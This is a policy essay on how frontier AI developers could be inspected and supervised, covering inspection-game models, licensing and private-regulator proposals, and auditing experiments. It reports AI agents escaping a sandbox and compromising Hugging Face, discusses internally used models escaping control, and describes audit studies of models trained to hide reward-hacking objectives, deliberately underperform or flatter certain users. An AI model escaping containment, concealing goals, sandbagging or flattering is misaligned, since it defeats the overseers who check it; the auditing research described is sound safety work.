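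The only stable outcome, or equilibrium, is for both sides to act unpredictably, each with a frequency that leaves the other indifferent between its options. Rauhut and Junker, in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (2009), give the two frequencies in their simplest form:

- inspection rate = gain from the breach ÷ fine
- violation rate = cost of an inspection ÷ value to the inspector of finding a breach

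The fine appears only in the first line. If an inspection costs the office €2 million and finding a breach is worth €20 million to it, the developer skips the safeguard 10 percent of the time. Doubling the fine lets the office inspect half as often but doesn't change how often the developer skips the safeguard. Rewards for good behaviour don't change it either. Tsebelis applied the result to regulated industries and concluded that a government that wants fewer violations should change the inspectors' payoffs.

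Skill affects both rates, because an inspector who often misses breaches gets less out of each inspection. Dividing both formulas by the chance that an inspection finds a breach gives these results for the same developer:

| Chance that an inspection finds a breach | Fine | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | €1.2 billion | 8.3% | 10% |
| 100% | €2.4 billion | 4.2% | 10% |
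| 50% | €1.2 billion | 17% | 20% |
| 20% | €1.2 billion | 42% | 50% |

The costs and values are invented, so the percentages don't predict how real developers would behave. In this game, better inspectors reduce violations but higher fines do not, and that result does not depend on these numbers. It makes expertise more valuable than Becker's condition suggests.

*Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990) contains two immediate objections to Tsebelis's result and his defense of it. Bianco argued that the two sides meet repeatedly, and Ordeshook that real enforcement involves more than two players. Bianco's point applies strongly to AI, where a handful of developers will deal with the same office for years.

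The result also changes if the inspector benefits from the fine. In the model of Kolokoltsov and colleagues, the inspector collects the fine, so a higher fine makes inspection more attractive, and violations fall. An office that kept its fines, or whose officials built their reputations on large ones, would behave more like the inspector in this model.

A third solution is for the inspector to make a binding promise. *Audit Games* (2013) models a defender, such as a hospital checking its employees' conduct, that commits to an inspection plan before the other side acts. The defender does better than in any equilibrium without commitment. In the worked example, an office with perfect inspectors could make compliance the better choice every time by binding itself to inspect 9 percent of releases. The promise is hard to keep once everybody complies and the inspections look like a waste of money.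 A law can help by setting a minimum number of inspections. India's data protection rules, for example, require yearly audits of the most important data holders, but the AI Act sets no such minimum. A government can also hand the monitoring to a supervisor with separate rewards, but *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) notes that such a supervisor may collude with the party it monitors.

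Rauhut and Junker tested the game on 196 people in a laboratory in Leipzig. Some participants could steal money from each other, and others could pay to inspect them. A theft gained 5 points, and the punishment was either 6 or 25 points. In equilibrium, the higher punishment should have reduced the inspection rate from 83 to 20 percent and left theft at 50 percent. In the experiment, both fell, and theft responded more strongly than inspection. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009), which appears to analyze the same experiment, Rauhut adds that people learn only slowly in such games. In *Encouraging Compliance* (2014), Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues also found that fines deterred violations, though in a version of the game where theory predicts this.

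A developer's lawyers may calculate better than the Leipzig participants did, but they will have far fewer rounds to learn how often an office inspects, and models change quickly enough that the two sides may never settle into an equilibrium. Tsebelis accepted that a higher penalty can plausibly reduce violations in the short run. The game therefore gives little reason to keep fines low, though it gives a better reason not to employ fewer inspectors just because fines are high.

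### Persuasion first, penalties later

When a regulator deals with the same firms repeatedly, each side can respond to what the other did last time. Ayres and Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), recommend tit-for-tat, in which the regulator starts by cooperating, punishes a firm that cheats, and forgives it once it complies again. Ayres and Braithwaite arrange the regulator's responses in a pyramid. Officials do most of their work at the base, where they try to persuade firms to comply. If that fails, they send a warning letter, then impose a civil penalty, prosecute, suspend the firm's licence and finally revoke it.

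Ayres and Braithwaite's case for persuasion is partly practical. Persuasion takes few resources, while a mining inspectorate that prefers to punish will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. Firms that expect punishment look for loopholes, and officials write ever more detailed rules to close them. Regulators also have to rely heavily on persuasion, they add, where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, as it does in general-purpose AI.

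The other part concerns motives. Braithwaite had interviewed executives and watched inspections in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes, and found managers who took costly steps to comply even when they faced almost no legal risk. Treating such people as cheats can destroy their goodwill, but others will exploit a regulator that only persuades. The fieldwork showed that both kinds exist but not how common each is. The book quotes one estimate, an educated guess by the head of American price controls in the Second World War, that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it and the other 75 percent would obey if the 5 percent faced a credible threat.

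The enforcement pyramid needs steps at every level of severity. A regulator whose only sanction is to close a television station will rarely use it, and the station knows this. The EU has a fairly complete pyramid, from informal dialogue through requests and evaluations to fines and withdrawal. The one missing step is an order to improve a poor assessment of systemic risk. New York and California have few steps between a conversation and a lawsuit, apart from New York's daily penalty.

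Tit-for-tat also requires the regulator to notice cheating. If inspectors find a breach one time in five, the first discovery comes on average at the fifth inspection, and until then the regulator rewards the cheating firm with cooperation. Close cooperation can also lead to capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the firms it oversees. Ayres and Braithwaite would guard against this by giving public interest groups a formal role. In *responsive regulation*, a later summary on his website, Braithwaite argues more bluntly that money will corrupt regulation unless some third party takes part.

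### Paying private regulators to oversee AI

Bova, Di Stefano and Han, in *Both eyes open* (2023), modelled a market in which AI companies must hire a private regulator licensed by the government. The companies race to market a new capability, and skipping safety work makes a company faster but risks a disaster. Each regulator decides whether to pay for good staff and tools. In the main results, a good regulator catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time and slows it to half the speed of a safe one, while a poor regulator catches none. Companies see how much effort the regulator makes before they decide how safe to be.

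The government can pay the regulators in one of two ways. A bounty rewards a regulator only for catching an unsafe company. Under what Bova and colleagues call vigilant incentives, the government always pays, but takes the money back if the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have found.

Bounties fail completely because companies behave safely when they see a good regulator, so it catches nobody and earns nothing. The regulator then stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again. Vigilant incentives work if the payment exceeds the extra cost of being a good regulator, because a regulator that deters everybody still gets paid. Bova and colleagues simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that copy their more successful peers. Many regulators became good where the risks justified it, but some grew complacent after a period of safe behaviour.

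This result differs from that of the inspection game, where a larger reward for finding breaches reduces violations, because the companies have different information. In the inspection game they choose without knowing whether an inspection will come, so some breaches remain to be found, whereas in the AI model they watch the regulator first and adjust. An office that judged its officials by the number or size of their fines would in effect be rewarding them for finding breaches, and this would work less well the more visible its testing programme was.

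Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a single government regulator that has the same 60 percent detection rate. The government regulator reduced risk more, and it stopped all unsafe behaviour in cases where society would want companies to be safe. It did worse overall because it also slowed companies where the risks were low, whereas private regulators stopped investing in those cases. This result depends on the assumptions that the government regulator never adjusts its effort, though a real office could, and that a disaster harms only the company that causes it, as in the basic version of the model. When they added large harms to the public, slowing companies too much was no longer an important concern.

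The state would still have to pay for expertise if it relied on private regulators, because it must find a breach itself before it can take money back from a regulator that missed it. The model also has far more companies than there are at the frontier of AI, and Bova and colleagues concede that nobody knows what detection rate to expect. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits that check whether an operator has removed particular data from a trained model. Its assumptions favor the auditor even more, since the auditor already knows the trained model's relevant technical characteristics, perhaps from an official register.

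### Catastrophes, unclear rules and reputation

Becker's condition compares the fine with the developer's gain and leaves out the harm to everybody else. That is acceptable for small harms, where the state can tolerate some violations because catching every offender would cost too much. If a breach could cause hundreds of billions in damage, a violation rate of 10 percent is intolerable, and no court could collect a fine that large. The fine would also come after the damage. For such risks an office needs powers to act beforehand, such as testing a model before release or keeping it off the market. Ayres and Braithwaite make a similar argument about irrational firms, which the regulator must be able to stop because no penalty deters them.

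The models mostly assume that a developer knows whether it is complying. An OECD list of reasons why regulation fails starts with failure to understand the law and lists failure of deterrence separately. Unclear rules also weaken deterrence, because a developer that tries to comply may still expect a fine. Suppose that inspectors catch a real breach 20 percent of the time but also penalise a compliant developer 5 percent of the time. Complying then lowers the risk of a penalty at each inspection by only 15 percentage points, and the inspection rate needed in the worked example rises from 42 to 56 percent. If officials penalised compliant developers 15 percent of the time, even inspecting every release would not be enough. Clear guidance can therefore reduce the number of inspections needed.

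Damage to reputation, however, can make even a small fine an effective deterrent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds the reputational loss to the fine, so that a company complies when the chance of detection times their sum exceeds the cost of compliance. If a public scandal would cost the developer 300 million, a fine of 1 million would deter it once the chance of detection passed 33 percent. Nobody has a reliable figure for the reputational loss. Executives who had been through scandals told Braithwaite and a colleague that they cared deeply about their company's reputation, although serious financial damage was not widespread. A breach can damage a developer's reputation only if people hear about it, and the AI Office may keep its evaluations of models confidential.

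## Arguments over what kind of body should oversee developers

Lawyers and policy researchers have argued for several years about who should inspect AI developers, a question that economists who model inspections mostly leave out. Some want officials who know each company well and can step in early, while others want government-licensed private firms to do the checking. They also disagree about whether duties should apply to particular models or to the whole company. Nobody has yet tried most of these arrangements for AI, so the case for each rests on reasoning and comparisons with other industries.

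### Standards, reports and licences

Much of the debate starts from the framework that Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper's 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They worried that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and that models spread quickly through leaks, theft or open release. They concluded that governments need ways to set safety standards, see what developers are doing and make them comply.

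Supervision and licensing differ mainly in when they enforce compliance. A supervisory authority could publicly name offenders, fine them or bar them from the market, but only after a breach. Under licensing, a developer needs permission before it acts. A licence to deploy a model resembles the approval of a medicine. Anderljung and colleagues also considered a licence to develop one, since someone could steal a model before its release and companies often use models internally first. The developer might have to prove that its security is adequate and assess the risks before training begins. American law already requires something similar for experimental aircraft and for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens.

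Anderljung and colleagues raise the main objections to their own proposal. Early rules could lock in immature science, licences could entrench the largest companies, and a regulator short of expertise would tend to defer to the industry. They would therefore develop standards and tests first, update the requirements regularly and subsidise smaller developers' compliance costs. They would require licences only for activities where the evidence points to large-scale harm and milder methods look inadequate. They thought that licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive, but that judgment is out of date because models have become far more capable since. Their answer to the objection about entrenchment is weaker, because a subsidy can cover a newcomer's compliance costs but cannot shorten its wait for a licence.

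### Supervision by officials

Anderljung and colleagues took no view on which agency should have these powers. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by Wills, proposes giving them to supervisors like those who oversee banks. These AI supervisors could read internal documents, sit in on meetings and question staff at any level without first opening an investigation. They would have wide discretion over how to respond, and could choose to offer informal advice, demand a change, delay a launch or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. The proposal is therefore a form of licensing in which officials continue to supervise developers after granting the licence.

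Wills argues for discretion mainly because many of the gravest risks are still speculative, so detailed rules might address the wrong problems. Supervisors can watch developers closely, pass good practice from one to another, and intervene if the evidence of danger grows.

The longer article behind the proposal, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, limits supervision to cases that meet three conditions: no other form of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim outweighs the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision could actually achieve it. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three. The first is hard to confirm while the private alternatives remain untried. The third depends heavily on recruitment. Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, puts hiring first among the ways to build government capacity, but expects that governments won't be able to match private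 salaries.

Officials with this much freedom may treat two companies differently for no good reason, and a company may not know how to satisfy them. Wills relies on careful design and good appointments to prevent this, which is a weak safeguard. Companies also need to know the reasons for a decision and have a way to appeal it. But the alternative to supervision may be ad hoc decisions rather than clear rules. *The AI Ad Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* relays a warning from the policy analyst Neil Chilson about the White House's refusal to let Anthropic widen access to a model. Chilson argues that arbitrary, informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favour insiders. A statutory supervisor could be less arbitrary, as long as its informal advice didn't become a veto that nobody could challenge.

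Another fear is that supervisors will take on more and more subjects. Wills would limit supervisors to the most capable developers and the most serious risks. Michael Bennett, who builds on Wills's work, adds that concerns such as privacy and discrimination would then need a clear, separate way to be addressed, and admits that this is hard to do.

Supervisors would also hold secrets that hackers want, so Wills asks for strong information security. Bennett would have officials examine a model's weights at the developer's offices instead of taking a copy. Thieves would then have one fewer copy to target, though the officials' notes and reports would still be worth stealing.

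### A dedicated team for each company

Bennett wants continuous supervision by a team that works on only one company. The team would receive frequent reports and automated data, meet the developer's staff regularly and make unscheduled inquiries. It would normally check how the developer manages risk, and might repeat an evaluation itself if the result looked surprising. It could ask for the model's written reasoning, logs of its outputs with customers' identities removed, and versions of the model without safety training. It probably wouldn't ask for training algorithms, because they are highly sensitive and seem unlikely to help. Bennett doubts the team would need a permanent desk at the company.

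Companies can prepare for predictable inspections, and safety can deteriorate between inspections. A dedicated team for each company is expensive, but there are few companies to cover. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest banking groups. Bennett counts three to six American companies at the frontier of AI, so the same staffing would take 45 to 120 people. If many more companies developed AI with dangerous capabilities, a government would probably need lighter oversight for some of them.

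Closeness makes capture more likely, because officials who meet the same engineers every week may come to think as they do or hope for a job with them. Bennett accepts this and borrows remedies from Wills, including making supervisors wait several years before joining a company they supervised, reviewing all companies together on a single topic, and reassigning supervisors to a different company at least every five years. Five years is a long time in AI, and a supervisor assigned to a company when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would still not have had to move. Faster rotation would reduce the risk of capture but lose some of the detailed knowledge that justifies having a dedicated team.

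The team would also depend on the developer to select and organise much of what it reads. Bennett replies that this problem is worse under every other form of regulation. That argument is persuasive for regulators that rely on periodic reports, but less so for a private regulator with a direct feed of the company's data.

### Private regulators under licence

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) centres on such regulators. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies the scheme would cover. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments cannot turn broad aims into technical requirements quickly enough. Governments therefore leave the details to standards bodies, whose committees consist largely of industry engineers, although many of the choices are political. In a regulatory market, which resembles the one Bova and colleagues modelled, the government would set only the outcomes,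 and private regulators hired by developers would choose the methods. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and could lose their licences if they failed to achieve the outcomes.

Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. In their example, the government sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, whose testers try to defeat a model's safeguards. A group of experts grants licences only to companies whose tests warrant "high confidence" that the model would not help non-state groups make such weapons. The experts decide what counts as high confidence and can add more specific measures later. The same company could hold licences in several countries, so a developer could satisfy several governments by contracting with one company, while each government kept its own standards.

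A developer that chooses and pays its regulator may look for an undemanding one. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the oversight of Boeing's 737 MAX as warnings about weak government control of such regulators. To guard against this, they would rely on government audits, the threat of losing a licence, limits on market share, and competitors with a reason to expose cheating. They also expect a government to oversee five or ten regulators more easily than 1,000 companies.

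That last advantage mostly disappears at the frontier, where, by Bennett's count, an American government might have as many private regulators to watch as developers. Hadfield and Clark accept that competition is hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a particular type of AI. Outcomes are also harder to measure than in their example of self-driving cars, where officials can compare accident rates. The government can't wait for a biological attack to learn that a red-teaming company was incompetent, so it has to judge the tests themselves, and Hadfield and Clark concede that it would still need more technical experts of its own. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) presents regulatory markets alongside registration of frontier models, so these markets need not replace direct contact between the state and developers.

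*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which a government commission would license several private certifiers. The certifiers would set standards and audit each participating developer once a year. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over injury or property loss caused by customers who misuse its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

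Ball distrusts a central regulator partly because many groups, including lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, could lobby it to hold back products that compete with them. Agencies are also slow to adopt new technology, and legislatures may not fund them properly. Ball doesn't consider recruitment a problem specific to government, since by most accounts the British and American testing institutes had hired capable people.

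To stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence. Every developer it had certified would then lose its protection, so careful developers would have reason to avoid negligent certifiers. Because there are so few developers, the commission might not dare to use this power. If most of them shared a certifier, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits. Ball calls the sanction blunt and reserves it for serious misconduct, but the outline gives the commission no milder one.

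The scheme would also take away some victims' right to claim damages from the developer. Ball replies that nobody sues a telephone company because a fraudster used its lines, and that legislators could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes attaching legal duties to large developers as companies, an approach that either officials or private regulators could adopt. Its sample wording covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced AI.

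Most laws decide which models to cover by the computing power used in training, which can miss capable ones. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024, could outperform many frontier models at mathematics and programming. It would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a Californian bill that the governor vetoed that month. Models such as o1 gain much of their ability from computing power used while they answer a question. Even the amount used in training is hard to define, because somebody must decide whether to count failed runs or the computing power used to make training data. Some dangers also come from how a company is run rather than from any one model. For instance, it might guard a valuable algorithm badly or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff.

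A developer might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the law already has tests for companies under common control, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. They say they have no very good answer to the possibility that smaller companies will build dangerous models cheaply, though they expect the largest developers to need special oversight in any case. A law could also combine the two approaches and impose duties on the whole company once it has trained one large model. New York's law already has criteria for both the model and the company's revenue.

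### A model used only inside the company

The proposals differ in how soon anyone outside a company would know about a new model more capable than anything on the market if the company used it for its own research without releasing it. Such a model could still harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment, and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The Institute for Law & AI lists this among several containment failures that summer (LawAI, 2026).

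| Arrangement | What the body would learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to deploy (Anderljung and colleagues) | Nothing, unless the developer plans a wide release | When it applies for a licence |
| Licence to develop (Anderljung and colleagues) | Security measures and expected risks | Before training |
| Supervision (Wills) | New abilities and how staff use the model | At the next report, or when officials ask |
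| Dedicated team (Bennett) | The same, with data from internal monitoring | Probably within days or weeks |
| Regulatory market (Hadfield and Clark) | Whatever the private regulator requires | Possibly at once, through a data feed |
| Private certifier (Ball) | Whether the developer meets the certifier's standards | At the yearly audit |
| Company-based disclosure (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | Major new abilities, tests and precautions | At fixed intervals and before or at major decisions |

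A licence to deploy would not cover a model that is never deployed. A licence to develop would alert officials early, but before training they could only predict what the model would do, and they would need later reports to find out.

Supervisors could ask about the finished model and delay its use. This case is Bennett's main reason for supervising continuously. He expects the most serious risks to come from models that companies use internally for AI research, where a model might undermine the safety of its successors or escape the company's control. An annual audit would come too late for many such problems. If the developer started using the model at a random point in the year, Ball's certifier would examine it six months later on average, whereas DeepSeek went from V3 to R1 in about a month. Under Ball's scheme, the developer could still be sued for harm from its own use of a model,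 which gives it a reason to be careful but gives the government no information in advance.

Hadfield and Clark's red-teaming example concerns misuse by outsiders, who have no access to a model that the developer uses only internally. The government would have to set a separate outcome for internal use, such as a low risk that the model escapes or is stolen. A private regulator with a live data feed might then notice trouble sooner than an official who waits for a quarterly report, the normal interval for California's summaries of internal risks. Early warning therefore depends more on whether the developer's duties cover internal use, and on how often the developer has to report, than on whether the overseeing body is public or private.

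All of these bodies could miss a model that the developer hid. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how governments should prepare for much more powerful AI, recommends protecting whistleblowers and giving governments better powers to gather information, while avoiding overregulation in the short term. A government that followed this advice might well hear about the hidden model from an employee. But it might lack the power to stop the developer from using the model, because the essay recommends delaying stronger regulation until the need for it is clear.

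### Helping developers and policing them

Developers may keep quiet about their problems if the officials who advise them can also fine them. Ball uses this to argue against a government regulator. Developers need to exchange sensitive safety information, but antitrust law makes it risky to do so directly. They may not trust an agency that could use the information against them or pass it to another regulator. Ball prefers a neutral private body and points to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that has arranged such exchanges.

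Wills expects the same supervisors to share good practice at first and to delay or stop projects later if necessary. Companies that cooperate can expect lighter oversight, so the supervisors' power to punish gives them a reason to talk. The European Commission offers a similar bargain to companies that sign the Code of Practice. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Commission plans to focus on whether signatories keep to the code, and promises them "increased trust". This may encourage developers to sign and be frank. It may also make officials slow to punish a company they have trusted, because a serious breach would suggest they had misjudged it.

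These arguments apply to different kinds of information. The threat of a fine helps officials obtain documents that the law requires, but it can discourage a developer from voluntarily reporting a near miss or a worrying test result. A joint unit could promise not to fine a company for a problem it reports promptly and voluntarily, unless the company was reckless or lied. This would weaken deterrence slightly, and it makes most sense for problems that officials would be unlikely to discover on their own.

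The AI Office promotes the European AI industry, helps developers comply with the rules, and enforces those rules. Responsibility for the industry's growth gives officials a reason to be lenient without making developers more candid, so the case for moving promotion to another body is stronger than the case for moving guidance.

### Testers and enforcers

A developer may give testers deeper access if their findings cannot go straight into a case against it. Separating testing from enforcement also makes regulatory capture harder. Wills suggests dividing supervision among several overlapping agencies, so that a company would have to win over all of them.

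Separating enforcement from testing causes delay and duplication. Supervision is attractive largely because the official who notices a problem can act on it. A separate enforcer has to wait for the testers' findings and needs its own experts, who are scarce, to understand them. It may also not act on the findings if it has other priorities.

Two of the proposals keep testers separate but give them some connection to the authorities. Anderljung and colleagues want outside testers' results to be public or to go to a regulator. Ball would consider giving the head of the American testing institute a seat on the commission that licenses certifiers. Neither proposal settles how much testers should tell the authorities. Developers will treat testers as police if they report everything, but without any reporting, a dangerous result may never reach anyone who can act on it. A duty to report only serious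 dangers, defined in advance, would preserve much of the developers' trust. The AI Office needs no such arrangement because it can both test and enforce, but developers know that whatever its testers find may lead to a fine.

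## Experiments on inspectors and auditors

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment at factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. The economists worked with the state's pollution regulator to measure how far auditors favour the companies that choose and pay them, and to test a remedy.

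Since 1996, a court order has required heavily polluting plants in Gujarat to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the plant's pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm for false reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements and making up the results.

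The researchers randomly moved 233 of the experiment's 473 plants to a new system for the audits of 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, they chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

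Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, where auditors didn't expect checks. For airborne dust, auditors had reported 93 percent of these plants as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 percent above it. In the auditors' reports, 73 percent of the dust figures fell in the band just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

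The new system cut such false readings by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. This is strong evidence that the rules changed the auditors' behaviour, because better auditors joining the new system could not explain a difference within the same firms.

Six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The average is sensitive to extreme readings, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

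The regulator's penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest plants responded. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in fewer than 10 percent of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent where it was over ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore helped where a bad report was likely to have serious consequences. A unit such as AISI, which can publish accurate findings but cannot punish anyone, should not expect the same response unless the developer fears for its reputation or another authority acts.

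### Paying and re-checking auditors of AI

The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors would pocket a higher fee if nobody checked their work, and if checks were the only reform, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency because plants would choose their own auditors. A government that only set up a central fund for AI audits could not count on an 80 percent drop in false reports.

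The state pays the officials who test models, so the lesson about payment applies mainly to Ball's private certifiers and to Hadfield and Clark's licensed regulators. Government testers may face a similar pressure over access. AISI and CAISI test by agreement, so a developer that disliked their findings could give them less access next time. The Gujarat experiment did not examine this kind of dependence, but a legal right of access would remove it, much as the central fund removed the plants' control over fees.

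Random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy for AI. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked for the plants in the study, and each visit took about a day. AI has far fewer qualified evaluators, and they may need weeks to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive. A government could do this for AI developers, though a long assignment increases the risk of capture.

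Repeat checks are more promising because an evaluation of a model consists of many separate tests. A second team could repeat a random fifth of them if the developer kept the same version of the model available. This would expose careless or invented results, but not a weakness that both teams shared. Even an honest AI auditor may not know how to find the problem, whereas the auditors in Gujarat knew how to measure pollution and needed a reason to do it honestly.

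The second team also needs to be independent of the first. The engineering colleges were certified to audit a different class of plant, so they were not competing for the auditors' business. In a field as small as AI evaluation, the two teams might be former colleagues or might expect to swap roles the following year. The Gujarat study lasted only two years, and it warns that the colleges could eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

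The Gujarat reform appears to have been worth its cost. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, although both figures depend on strong assumptions. The regulator began changing its rules to make audits independent, according to 3ie, which publishes evaluations of development programmes.

### Random inspections and chosen ones

The same four economists also studied the Gujarat regulator's own inspectors in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). Their experiment doubled the inspection rate at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials had chosen themselves, and extreme violators were the most likely to face a severe penalty.

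When officials chose which plants to inspect, they concentrated heavily on the ones they suspected. Half of the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those that officials expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This simulated estimate assumes that officials try to cut pollution as much as possible, so it would be too high for a lazy or corrupt inspectorate. Officials also had poor information about the plants, and better monitoring would have reduced pollution further.

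Random inspections can still be useful. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in California that the state had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that it had not. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent after an inspection (95 percent confidence interval about 2 to 18 percent), and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent (interval 8 to 51 percent). The study compared a random visit with no visit, so it could not show whether inspectors would have done better by choosing workplaces themselves, and its findings are consistent with the Gujarat result.

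In congressional testimony under the same title, Levine (2012) reported signs that the benefit lasted at least five years. The researchers found no harm to jobs or company survival. Their estimate for sales was much less precise, ranging from an 8.4 percent fall to an 8.8 percent rise, so a substantial loss is possible. They also could not measure how much the threat of inspection alone made other companies safer.

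The California study is slightly weaker than its title suggests. The state chose workplaces at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it chose from, so they had to find comparable workplaces themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion over whether to visit a selected workplace. For these reasons, a US Department of Labor review with the same title treats the study as nonexperimental and rates its evidence as moderate. The review did find that the inspected and comparison workplaces had followed similar trends before the inspections.

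An AI office oversees only a handful of developers and can examine all of them, so its officials mostly have to choose which models, abilities and safeguards to test. The Gujarat results favour letting officials follow up incident reports and other warnings instead of keeping to a fixed schedule. Some random tests would still be worth the expense, because they show what the officials' own choices miss. Without the random visits in Gujarat, nobody could have known how well the regulator was choosing its targets. Random tests also make it harder for developers to predict what will be tested, which the inspection game suggests is valuable.

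Measuring whether inspections make AI safer would be much harder than counting injuries. The California researchers had 5,593 yearly observations of companies and still could not tell whether the benefit was closer to 2 or 18 percent. Six AI developers would take more than 900 years to provide that many observations, and the worst harms from AI are far rarer than workplace injuries.

An office would have to count something more common, such as near misses or the number of attempts needed to defeat a safeguard. Even these measures can mislead. Levine and colleagues avoided companies' own injury logs because inspectors often make companies keep better records, so a successful inspection can appear to cause injuries. Similarly, a developer might report more near misses after an inspection because its staff had started to report them properly.

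### Four teams and a hidden objective

The experiment closest to an AI audit avoided this problem by planting something for the auditors to find. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, in which a model seeks high scores from the system that grades it instead of doing what its users want. Four teams then examined the model without knowing its objective.

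Three of the four teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. The team that failed could use the model only through an API, whereas success came with access to the model's weights and training data, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

The result supports the case for deep access, but only one team worked with an API, and it might have failed because it lacked skill or luck. The experiment also combined access to the model's weights with access to its training data. If the training data revealed the objective, an office that obtained only the weights might do no better than the team that failed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) separates the two kinds of access. It calls access to a model's weights, architecture and internal activity "white-box", and groups training data with source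 code and the developer's own test results. "Black-box" access only lets an auditor send inputs and study the outputs.

Another 2025 experiment, by Taylor and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough for its auditors to identify models that deliberately underperformed. METR could not rule out such underperformance when it tested OpenAI's o3.

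### Better access and better questions

A human team can play such a game only once, because it then knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers trained the models in four ways and taught them not to confess. The agent, based on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. An attempt succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

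| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Letting the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

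The three best tools worked without access to the model's internals. One model, for example, gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but treated everyone else normally. When the agent made it write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs, while none of the white-box tools helped.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, but made the agent slightly worse on models with stronger training against confession. The attempt to make models more honest did particularly badly, because the models often confessed to faults they did not have and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

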